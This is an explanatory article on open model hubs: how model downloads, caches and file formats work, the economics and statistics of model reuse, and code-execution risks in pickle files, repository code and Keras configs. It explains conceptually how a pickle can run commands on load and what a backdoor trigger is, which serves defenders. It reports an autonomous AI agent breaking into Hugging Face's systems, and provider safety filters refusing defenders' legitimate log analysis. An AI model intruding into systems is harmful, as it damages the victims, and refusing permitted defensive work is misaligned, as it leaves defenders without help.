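# Open model hubs: what shared repositories of pre-trained models offer, and what their users risk

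## How a model hub works

An open model hub is a public service where anyone can publish, search for and download trained machine-learning models. Users mainly download a file of weights, the numbers that a model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Hubs exist because training a large model takes a great deal of data, hardware and money, while copying its weights takes only disk space and an internet connection. The largest hub by far is Hugging Face, which belongs to the company of the same name and held more than 3 million models in late 2026. A person or organisation that builds on a model someone else published is called a downstream user, and takes on the model's defects and terms of use along with its abilities.

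### One download, step by step

Suppose a programmer wants to run Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights from the French company Mistral AI. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, reduces the job to an import and one line of code, which Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives among its examples:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
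model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1")
```

The text in quotation marks is an address. "mistralai" is the namespace, the name of the account that published the model. The rest is the name of the repository, one model's folder on the hub. The "v0.1" is part of that name, though it looks like a version number. The line contains no signature or checksum, so the programmer is relying on the name alone.

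Hugging Face keeps each repository in Git, the system programmers use to track changes in source code. Every change creates a commit, which is identified by a 40-character hash. A revision is one fixed version of the repository under such a hash. The line above gives no revision, so the library uses the default, which according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* is "main", the branch that normally carries the publisher's latest version. If the publisher uploads new weights to main on Thursday, the same line fetches a different model on Friday than it did on Wednesday. Users who want the same files every time can add a commit hash to the line. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* warns that this must be the full hash, not the seven-character short form common elsewhere in Git.

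The library then requests config.json, a small text file that records details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and uses it to choose the Python class that fits the model. Next, it downloads the weights. If the repository has them in safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, the library uses that instead of the older pickle format. Very large models are split into several files, with an index showing which file holds each block of weights. The user loads the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, with a second, similar line of code.

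All of this is stored in a cache on the programmer's disk, and Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes its layout. This model's folder is named `models--mistralai--Mistral-7B-v0.1`. Inside it, the text file `refs/main` holds the commit hash that main pointed to at the last download. A folder under `snapshots` has the same hash as its name and looks like the repository, but contains only links to the actual files. Those files are under `blobs`, each named with a hash of its contents. In the documentation's example, a user has cached two revisions of a small model, EsperBERTo. The README differs between the revisions but the 321-megabyte weights file does not, so the disk holds two READMEs and one copy of the weights. Content hashes show whether two files are identical, but they are no evidence of who made a file or whether it is any good.

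The library then builds the model. It sets up the architecture, meaning the layers and the calculations inside each, and loads a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, into it. For example, BERT, an older language model from Google, is an architecture, and google-bert/bert-base-uncased is one checkpoint for it. The simplest procedure fills the architecture with random numbers and then overwrites them with the saved weights, which takes enough memory for two copies of the weights. Transformers can avoid this by setting up the architecture without any numbers until the saved weights are loaded.

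When the loaded model runs, the tokenizer turns a piece of text into numbers, and the layers process them to produce a probability for every possible next unit of text. The hub is no longer involved. Both the loading and the running happen on the programmer's own machine, in a process with the programmer's permissions.

Transformers already contains the Python code for Mistral 7B's architecture, but many newer models need code of their own. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) explains why. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, so a configuration file could describe them completely. Current ones often have parts that no library contains yet, such as a new way of encoding the position of each word. The publisher then has to ship Python code along with the weights, or every user would have to rewrite the architecture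 by hand. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China whose repository includes a Python file, configuration_deepseek.py.

Transformers runs such files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. The default is false, and Hugging Face advises changing it only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code they have read. This advice is sound, but it asks a lot of users who only want to download a model with one line of code.

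### What a repository holds

Software that loads a model finds the parts of its repository by file name, and many of these names have become standard. The source code of EasyDeL, a third-party library, contains a typical list, with separate names for the configuration, generation settings, chat template and model card. For people who use the model, the important distinction is between parts that a computer only reads and parts that it runs.

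| Part | Typical file | What it holds | Data or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | model.safetensors or pytorch_model.bin | The numbers learned in training | Data in safetensors; a pickle file can also run code |
| Configuration | config.json | Number of layers, vocabulary size and similar settings | Data, though the library chooses which code to run by it |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json | Rules for cutting text into units | Usually data; some models bring their own Python code for it |
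| Generation settings | generation_config.json | Defaults such as the maximum length of an answer | Data |
| Chat template | chat_template.jinja or chat_template.json | A script that turns a conversation into one text | Instructions |
| Python code (optional) | modeling_*.py, configuration_*.py | Layers and settings that the library lacks | Instructions, with the user's own permissions |
| Model card | README.md | Documentation: purpose, limits, licence, training data | Text for people, with some labels for the hub's search |

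The chat template is the easiest of these to overlook. A chat model takes one continuous text as input, and the template builds that text from the separate messages, adding markers to show where each turn begins. Anyone who edits the template can therefore change the model's input without changing its weights.

Weights are hard to classify in the last column. A file that holds only numbers cannot open a network connection or delete a folder. But the weights determine what the model writes, and a model that writes software or operates other programs can do damage even if its repository contains no hostile code.

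A file of pure weights is also incomplete. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) distinguish between self-contained formats, which let one command restore a whole model, and formats that store only part of the model and need its code from somewhere else. They rate weights-only files as relatively safe, but add that users must then trust whoever supplies the code. In the Mistral example, the code comes from the Transformers library. When Siddiq and colleagues load DeepSeek-R1, some of the code comes from the same account as the weights.

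Three formats come up constantly, and they serve different purposes:

- Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects of almost any kind. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building neural networks, traditionally saved weights with it. A pickle file can run code when someone opens it.
- Safetensors stores weights and simple metadata only, and has no means of running code. It exists to replace pickle for sharing models.
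- GGUF packs weights, settings and a chat template into a single file, for programs that run models on a personal computer.

Many repositories hold derivatives, which are models made from other models. There are four common ways to make one. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a general language model into a translator. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. It takes little storage but can't be used without the original model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, usually with no further training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but loses some accuracy.

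In its spring report on open source, Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. It also found that individuals and small groups concentrated on quantising, adapting and redistributing other people's models, so a user who downloads a compact version of a well-known model may well be getting it from someone other than its original developer. The number of these derivatives depends on how they are counted. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 113,000 according to the same report, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included.

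### From model collections to one dominant hub

Before hubs, research groups put trained networks on their own web pages or gathered them into curated collections, often called "model zoos". The companies behind the two leading frameworks then built sharing into their software. Google's TensorFlow Hub, from 2018, offered reusable models from Google and outside contributors, and moved into Kaggle, another Google service, in 2023. PyTorch Hub followed in 2019, with the aim of making research reproducible, according to its entry in the reference list of *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a review of research on model reuse. PyTorch Hub stores no models itself. Digregorio and colleagues explain that the models sit on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short script that fetches and builds it. The PyTorch team keeps an official list, but the loading command accepts any public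 GitHub repository.

Hugging Face began as a chatbot company and had become a platform for models by 2019, according to *Hugging Face*, an investor's profile of the firm by Osman, Sewell and Balasinorwala. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which analysed five years of weekly downloads for 851,000 models, describes it as the world's main place since that year for sharing open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which explains their access to the data but also gives them an interest in ranking the company first, though no other count puts a different hub first. It probably helped that the hub works with more than a dozen software libraries, whereas TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub each served one framework, and that account holders can publish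 without anyone's approval.

Hugging Face has grown quickly, reaching 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, close to double the year before. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put it at more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The purchase should close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face's documentation gives the same figure for models but about twice Huang's figures for datasets and applications, so the totals other than models need some caution. Siddiq and colleagues counted around 2.1 million models in January, which means the hub gained some 900,000 in about eight months, or more than 3,000 a day. They conclude that reviewing models by hand is impractical.

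Most of these models get little use beyond their makers. Hugging Face reports that about half have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular, roughly one in ten thousand, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads are a loose measure of use, though. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the hub counts requests for certain files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds to the total each time, while a company that fetches a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one.

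Comparisons between publishers are even less exact. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares Alibaba's own figure of over 3 billion downloads in six months with Hugging Face's figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Nothing shows that Alibaba and Hugging Face counted downloads in the same way, so Qwen probably does lead, but by an unknown margin.

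The other hubs differ mostly in whom they serve and where the model runs. ModelScope, from Alibaba, is the closest to Hugging Face in design, with repositories that anyone can publish and a similar loading library. Its users are mainly in China. Kaggle Models is part of Google's site for data-science competitions. It ties models closely to Kaggle's notebooks, which run in Google's cloud, so a model can run there without being downloaded to the user's computer. Digregorio and colleagues note that Kaggle relies on this isolation for security and documents no scanning of what users upload. Ollama is primarily a program for running models on one's own machine. It has a library of models under short names, mostly quantised and in GGUF, and can also fetch GGUF files from Hugging Face. Users start a conversation by typing a model's name and rarely see a repository.

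### Hubs and package registries

A model hub works much like a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, which lets anyone publish software under a name and lets anyone install it with one command. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, groups model hubs with package registries. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) treats a pre-trained model as a dependency of the program that uses it, like any package.

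The two kinds of service are most alike in matters of trust. Neither vets publishers before they upload, and on both, a user requests a name and receives whatever its holder has put there. On both, dependencies can also have dependencies of their own. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face through their chains of fine-tuning and found chains up to 40 models long. Of the models that others had used as a base, 42.8% were themselves fine-tuned from another model. About 90% of the models in the set (98,436) descended from 161 base models. A fault in one of those 161 could reach many descendants, but the study did not look for faults, and fine-tuning may weaken a fault as well as pass it on.

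Models also depend on ordinary software packages. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work that found language model repositories frequently depended on packages with known security holes. Users therefore face risks from these packages as well as from the model itself.

Model hubs pose a new problem for reviewers because nobody can read a model's weights the way they read source code. A reviewer who distrusts a software package can compare its latest version with the previous one and see the added line that sends passwords to a server. Comparing two files of weights shows that several billion numbers have changed slightly, but not what the change does. The practical alternative is to run the model and watch what it does, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Rebuilding a model is also usually harder than rebuilding a package from source, because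 publishers often withhold the training data and the computing bill may be enormous.

Repairs travel differently too. When the author of a package fixes a mistake, programs that depend on it receive the fix with their next update. A fine-tuned or merged model contains its own altered copy of the original weights, so a corrected original does nothing for the descendants until somebody makes them again. (Adapters are an exception, since they load on top of the original, but one trained on the old weights may not suit the new ones.)

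Model hubs also record dependencies less reliably than software package registries do. A package that doesn't declare its dependencies usually breaks on installation, so its author soon finds out. A fine-tuned model runs whether or not its model card names the model it came from, so developers have little pressure to include that information. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, citing earlier research, reports that model dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked.

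Someone about to download a model from a hub therefore has four separate things to find out:

1. Is the file safe to open? This concerns the computer that loads the model, and the answer depends on the format, on any code in the repository and on the software that reads them.
2. Does the model behave as its publisher claims? A perfectly harmless file can contain a model with a hidden fault, or a different model from the one its name suggests.
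3. May the user use it? The licence, if there is one, may forbid the purpose in hand, and so may the licence of a model further up the chain.
4. Will it still be there? A publisher can delete or replace a repository, and the hub itself can change its owner or its rules.

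## What reuse saves and who gains from it

People put up with the work of finding all this out because a downloaded model gives them something they would otherwise have to pay for or do without. Advocates of open models tend to mention four benefits together: less computation, access for people who could never have trained the model, research that others can repeat, and the ability to run and inspect a model on one's own machines. These benefits go to different people, and some have better evidence behind them than others.

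### The saving in computation

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the units of text that the model processes. The 6 is the number of operations per weight and token. Running the model forwards takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, or four.

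Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters, roughly the size of Mistral 7B, on 2 trillion tokens. That requires 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. A data-centre graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about 40% of its rated speed, so a single one would take 2.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than six and a half years. A downstream user could fine-tune the finished model on 50 million tokens, about as much text as 400 novels, in about an hour and a half on the same GPU.

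| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 50 million |
| Operations | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU-hours | about 58,000 | about 1.5 |
| Rent, assuming $2 per GPU-hour | about $117,000 | about $3 |

The model and the hardware are the same in both columns, so the ratio of 40,000 to 1 equals the ratio of the token counts.

This calculation leaves out a lot on both sides. The original developer also pays for collecting and cleaning the text, for engineers, for trial runs and failures, and usually for further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The downstream user needs suitable examples, several attempts and a way of testing the result, all of which will probably cost far more than $3. The calculation also ignores memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, to store the weight and the values used to update it. That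 makes 112 gigabytes for this model, and an H100 typically has 80, so the user would have to split the work between two GPUs or train an adapter instead. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token, the formula should count only those active weights. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token.

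Reuse saves nothing on running the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so by the time a model of this size has produced 6 trillion tokens, running it has taken as much computation as training it did. A company with heavy traffic can spend more on running a free model than the developer spent on making it.

Multiplying 58,000 GPU-hours by the number of downloads would also overstate the saving, because most people who download a 7-billion-parameter model would never have trained one. Only organisations that would otherwise have done the training save that compute, and they tend to be well funded. Cursor, which makes a code editor, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

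### Access for people who could not train a model

Reuse gives people who couldn't train a model themselves access to one. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners who publish on Hugging Face. Three of them reused models because they lacked the computing resources to train their own. The researchers recruited from the site's most prolific publishers, so other users probably had even less hardware.

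Users don't need their own GPU, either. Where the licence allows it, any company can host an open-weight model and sell its output, so several hosts can compete to serve the same model. Reporting on Hugging Face's fall 2026 survey, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 did better in a test of designing web pages from a single prompt, but one narrow test is weak evidence that the two models are equivalent. On a broader ranking, leading open models matched the scores of closed ones two to five months later. Users who can accept that delay could pay much less.

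### Research that others can repeat

Researchers can repeat a published result in two ways. They can run the same model again and check the reported scores, which requires the weights, the exact revision and the test data. Or they can train the model again, which also requires the training data, the training code and a large budget.

Hubs make it much easier to rerun a model. A paper can cite a commit hash, which lets readers fetch the exact files the paper used, provided the publisher has left them up. *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2024) collected 14,296 models in the summer of 2023, and about one in six (2,321) had become unavailable by November.

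Remaking a model has become harder. In a sample of the most downloaded models, Longpre and colleagues found that those with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025. Even good documentation may not be enough to reproduce a model. Two of the 2023 interviewees had followed publishers' instructions with the same data and hardware but failed to get the published results.

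Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes much more than most model developers. Along with the final weights, it shares training data and checkpoints from different stages of training, so other researchers can study how a model changes as it learns. These files need an unusual amount of storage. In August, Ai2 (2026) announced an agreement under which Hugging Face roughly tripled the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes and exempted its downloads from the usual speed limits.

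### Running a model on one's own machines

People who run a model themselves can use it on data that they are unwilling or forbidden to send elsewhere. One engineer in the 2023 interviews, for example, would not send a sensitive dataset through Hugging Face's own hosted service. No provider can change or withdraw their copy of the model, or refuse a request. They can also record the numbers that pass through each layer, switch off parts of the network, or compare two versions weight by weight, whereas a hosted service normally returns only the finished answer.

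Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team ran into refusals in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. The team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 attack events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models behind commercial interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of genuine attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and finished within hours. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

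Hugging Face has a stake in this account because its business depends on open models. It published neither the blocked requests nor a comparison with other methods, and its statement that the work would usually take days is an estimate. The refusals are plausible, though, because a filter that checks only the text of a request cannot identify who sent it. The company advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

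Attackers can also use open-weight models without a host's restrictions. Hugging Face does not know whether the intruder used such a model or a hosted one whose safeguards had been bypassed, and it says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The solution also depended on Hugging Face having hardware that could run GLM-5.2, which many smaller victims of such an attack would lack.

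### How people choose models and where they use them

The 2023 interviews are now largely out of date on which models are available, but they are still useful on how people choose between them. Jiang and colleagues describe four stages: deciding whether an existing model suits the task, selecting one, testing it on the task, and deploying it. Almost all the interviewees relied on popularity to select a model, and one said that many downloads made a model a good starting point. Ten complained about missing information, nine complained about models that didn't perform as their publishers claimed, and only three mentioned security or privacy.

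A model's popularity is a poor indicator of how well it is documented. Among 63,182 repositories that the researchers also examined, the ninth most downloaded model, SpanBERT-large-cased, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card. Popularity also reinforces itself, because people who choose a model for its high download count raise the count that the next person sees, whether or not the model is the best one for the job.

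*PeaTMOSS* looked for models in finished software by searching public GitHub projects with at least five stars for 474 combinations of import statements and function calls that load a model in Python. Parsing the matching files to discard false hits, such as commented-out code, left 28,575 projects. In 15,129 of these, the call itself named a model that could be matched to one on a hub. This produced 44,337 links to 2,530 models, less than 1% of the 281,638 in the dataset. The 362 models on PyTorch Hub saw about as much use as the 281,276 on Hugging Face, so a hub's size was a poor guide to its importance for software.

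This method misses private software, other programming languages, and programs that read the model's name from a settings file. The 1% is therefore a lower bound on reuse, and it is a snapshot from 2023, before most of today's language models existed. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) tracks the reuse of models in software over time.

Much reuse takes place on the hub itself and so never reaches GitHub. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the labels in which publishers name the model they started from. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members. IBM's base model had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but those lines extended the tree to five generations.

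They also compared the models' labels and descriptions, treating them like DNA. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. Publishers of derivatives apparently make similar changes, moving towards shorter and more standardised documentation, English-only support and, in many cases, more permissive licences. The comparison covers what people wrote about the models, not the weights, so it doesn't show how similarly the models behave.

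### How unevenly downloads are spread

The most careful count of downloads comes from Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal logs. They found that 2,875 models were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of the 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025. These models made up about 0.15% of the hub and accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently by mistaking the weekly cut-off for the size of the whole group. Downloads are extremely concentrated even with the correct figure of 2,875 models.

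Newer figures show the same pattern. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads by August 2026. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* found that the top 50 publishers accounted for 80.22% of all downloads.

The share of models that are barely used is less certain. According to Hugging Face's spring report, about half had fewer than 200 downloads, while theCUBE Research gives 85.6% for the summer. The summer figure would leave about 426,000 models with at least 200 downloads, but Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 a year earlier using a stricter method. A model's lifetime download total cannot fall, so unless publishers deleted several hundred thousand models that people had used, the two counts use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

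All these numbers are a poor measure of use, partly because of the automated tests mentioned in the previous section. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, have a test that repeatedly downloads a small model called OPT-125M, although hardly anyone uses that model. AI World points out that some people also download a model repeatedly to raise its count. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises summer figures in which all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for searching text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. By comparison, Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for the entire hub over five years, after removing repeats.

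They removed repeats by counting each user at most once a day per model. For many comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, reasoning that old test scripts account for much of that traffic. Both corrections are sensible but crude. A test that runs every night is still counted 365 times a year, and the age cutoff excludes a three-year-old model even if a hospital uses it every day.

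Likes, which users give to bookmark a model or show approval, measure something different from downloads. The AI Wire reports that only one model appeared in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. No model from 2026 was in the top 25 by downloads, and thirteen were dated 2022. Some of the thirteen are probably older. Laufer and colleagues found that Hugging Face gives every model from before March 2022 a creation date in that month.

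### Do hubs democratise AI?

When announcing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, Huang wrote that open models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced capabilities without training every model from scratch. He has a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells the hardware most of them would use, but it is still worth testing properly. That involves several questions, starting with who can publish models and whose models people download.

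Anyone with an account can publish, and for a while downloads also spread across more developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, according to Longpre and colleagues. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted, developers outside the top 20 went from 20% of downloads to more than half, even though the researchers credited each download of a derivative to the developer of the base model. The finding that 50 publishers have 80% of downloads seems to conflict with this because it includes years of automated traffic to old models from large organisations, which Longpre and colleagues excluded.

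Concentration began rising again in 2025 for models, developers and countries, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, took 14% of downloads of recent models. Other publishers also came to depend more on a few sources for their base models. According to The AI Wire's summary, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models. Open models still make up the smaller part of AI. Nagle and Yue, cited by Longpre and colleagues, found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

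Hardware also limits who gains from reuse. The mean size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening between a minority with powerful machines and everyone else. An engineer in the 2023 interviews had already said that most teams with few resources could not run the largest models.

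A low median is weak evidence that users can't run larger models, however. A model of 400 million parameters is often enough for searching documents or sorting images, and a user with many GPUs might still choose one because it is fast and cheap. There are also far more small models to download. To account for this, the ATOM Project, which tracks open language models, compared only the ten most popular models in each size class. In that comparison, which Hugging Face cites, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion.

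Small users gain most from derivatives. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes, too much for many laptops, but at 4 bits it needs 3.5. According to The AI Wire, Qwen itself published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to the GGUF format, so users mostly depend on other people for versions they can run. Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts which mostly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of recent models.

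Statistics on derivatives can hide this benefit. *The ATOM Report* (2026) excludes both conversions for local use and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. That is reasonable for a study of how developers build on each other's work, but for someone with an ordinary laptop, the conversion may be the only version that runs. Even with quantisation, some models are too large for most people to run. The largest GGUF models, which anyone may download, have about 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

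Derivatives therefore widen access to models much more than control over them. Someone who adapts a model can change its tone or teach it a specialised task for a few dollars, but inherits its tokenizer, its architecture and most of what it learned from its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that when developers withhold the data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on their models. This is consistent with the ancestry figures in the previous section, where about 90% of the traced models descend from 161 base models.

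Speakers of smaller languages have the most to gain from adapting models that large companies did not make for them. Some have done so, but the overall shift is towards English. Laufer and colleagues found that more than 75% of the models with a language label list English, while Chinese, in second place, has 4.4%. As models are repeatedly fine-tuned, their labels tend to change from multilingual to English only.

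## Model files that can run code

People with ordinary laptops often depend on a stranger's conversion of a well-known model, and they have to open the file to find out whether it works. Opening it may be unsafe, because some model files run code chosen by the publisher as they load.

A malicious model file is a repository or file that attacks the computer that loads it, regardless of what its weights do. A backdoored model is one whose weights produce harmful behaviour when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Suppose Anna and Ben each share a spam filter. Anna's weights are harmless and sort mail well, but her file also contains code that copies the user's passwords to a server while the file is loading, before the filter has read any email. Ben's file holds only numbers and loads safely, but he trained the filter to let through any email containing a certain odd phrase. Months later,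 an email with that phrase in its footer arrives and gets through. Running the filters on a machine with no passwords and no network connection would stop Anna's attack but not Ben's. Fixing Ben's filter requires new weights, which would not make Anna's file any safer.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. Python carries them out in order, using a stack, a pile of values on which each instruction puts things or takes them off. PyTorch checkpoints usually keep their weights in a type of dictionary called OrderedDict, and rebuilding one goes roughly like this:

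1. Import `OrderedDict` from Python's `collections` module and put it on the stack.
2. Put an empty set of arguments on top of it.
3. Take both off, call the function with the arguments, and put the new dictionary on the stack.
4. Add the name and weights of each layer to the dictionary.

The GLOBAL instruction performs the import in step 1, and REDUCE performs the call in step 3. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) identifies these two as the instructions that can run code outside pickle's own virtual machine. The format doesn't limit which function GLOBAL imports, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. The remaining instructions can then rebuild the real weights, so the user gets a working model and no error message.

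Importing a module can run code even without a function call, because Python executes the module's code during the import. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* adds that creating an object may also call its constructor, which is a function. Python's documentation warns readers to unpickle only data they trust.

Some model files can run code by design, because a format that can restore almost any object must be able to call the functions that build it. Developers who want a safer format can either restrict which functions a file may call or give up restoring arbitrary objects.

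### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting restricts loading by replacing Python's reader with one that imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list. This is enough to rebuild plain tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold weights. Users originally had to turn the setting on, but it became the default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki illustrated the danger with a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance had attacked training runs on a large cluster, partly by putting hostile code into checkpoints.

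The restriction now prevents files that hold a whole model object from loading, and users who need other types of object must approve them one by one or switch the restricted mode off. *SafePickle* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that this mode blocks 15% of files on Hugging Face. According to PyTorch's error message, as it appears in Fedora's copy of the code, loading without the restriction "will likely succeed" but should be done only with a file from a trusted source. Someone in a hurry may well stop reading before the warning.

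The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a file could run code even with `weights_only=True` in every version up to 2.5.1, as GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) records. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, but people who had followed the official advice on an older version were at risk. Fedora's version of the fix makes the restricted mode refuse files in an old .tar format, which suggests that the restrictions had never fully covered that format. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, in which a crafted checkpoint corrupts the computer's memory and might run code that way. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) The mode is still worth using, because when it is off an attacker can run code without needing any such flaw.

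### What safetensors removes

The Safetensors format cannot restore arbitrary objects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a text header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the tensors, followed by their raw numbers. It contains no instructions for the program that reads it to run. The specification also requires the tensors to fill the data section without gaps, which leaves no room there for other data.

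The format is the default on Hugging Face, which owned it until it moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. Its simplicity limits it, because the layers and calculations still come from the library and the repository's other files, and several of those files can run code or make the library run it.

### Python code in the repository

The `trust_remote_code` setting lets Transformers run Python code from the repository. It is all or nothing, so a user cannot allow the code for a new attention layer while forbidding network access.

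Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with such code on five platforms. They included any repository that had the hub's tag for custom code, or a file that the loading libraries treat as code to run because of its name.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories (larger figures rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | all 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | all 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,200 of 69,000 |
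| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,200 of 193,000 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,700 of 2.1 million |

These shares are weak evidence of how often users encounter custom code, because the study counted repositories, not downloads. Some of the code may also no longer be needed, since libraries often add support for popular architectures later.

The researchers then traced which Python files could run during loading, which narrowed 128,487 files to 67,009. They scanned these with three programs that look for insecure code and with YARA, which searches for patterns typical of malware. On Hugging Face, each of the four tools flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. These figures overstate the danger. About 78% of the reports from one program, Bandit, concerned `assert`, a routine sanity check. Another 11% were for passwords written into the code, and more than 98% of the reports from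 a second program, CodeQL, were for careless comparison of secrets. Bandit looks for suspicious variable names such as "token", which is common in code for language models, so many of these reports are probably false alarms. Most of YARA's matches were for a file format used in 3D graphics.

Semgrep, the remaining program, produced the more worrying results. It flagged 1,691 repositories on Hugging Face, mostly because their code opened pickle files or similar data unsafely. A user who chooses a repository with safetensors weights might therefore still open a pickle file by allowing the repository's Python code to run. The study is good evidence of careless programming, but it did not confirm any attacks.

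Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions about the setting on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face. Some developers believed it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a revision and thought that doing one made the other unnecessary. Developers who understood the risk sometimes copied the repository and edited the code themselves to avoid the setting, but then had a private version to maintain. None of the five platforms isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer while it loads.

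### Settings that a library acts on

Even a plain-text configuration file can be dangerous, depending on how a library handles its contents. Digregorio and colleagues found an example in Keras, a library for building neural networks. Its .keras format describes a model's layers in JSON, a text format for structured data. Each entry names a Python module and a function or class within it, and Keras imported whatever the file named. An attacker could therefore list, in place of a layer, a function that runs system commands, even with `safe_mode` switched on.

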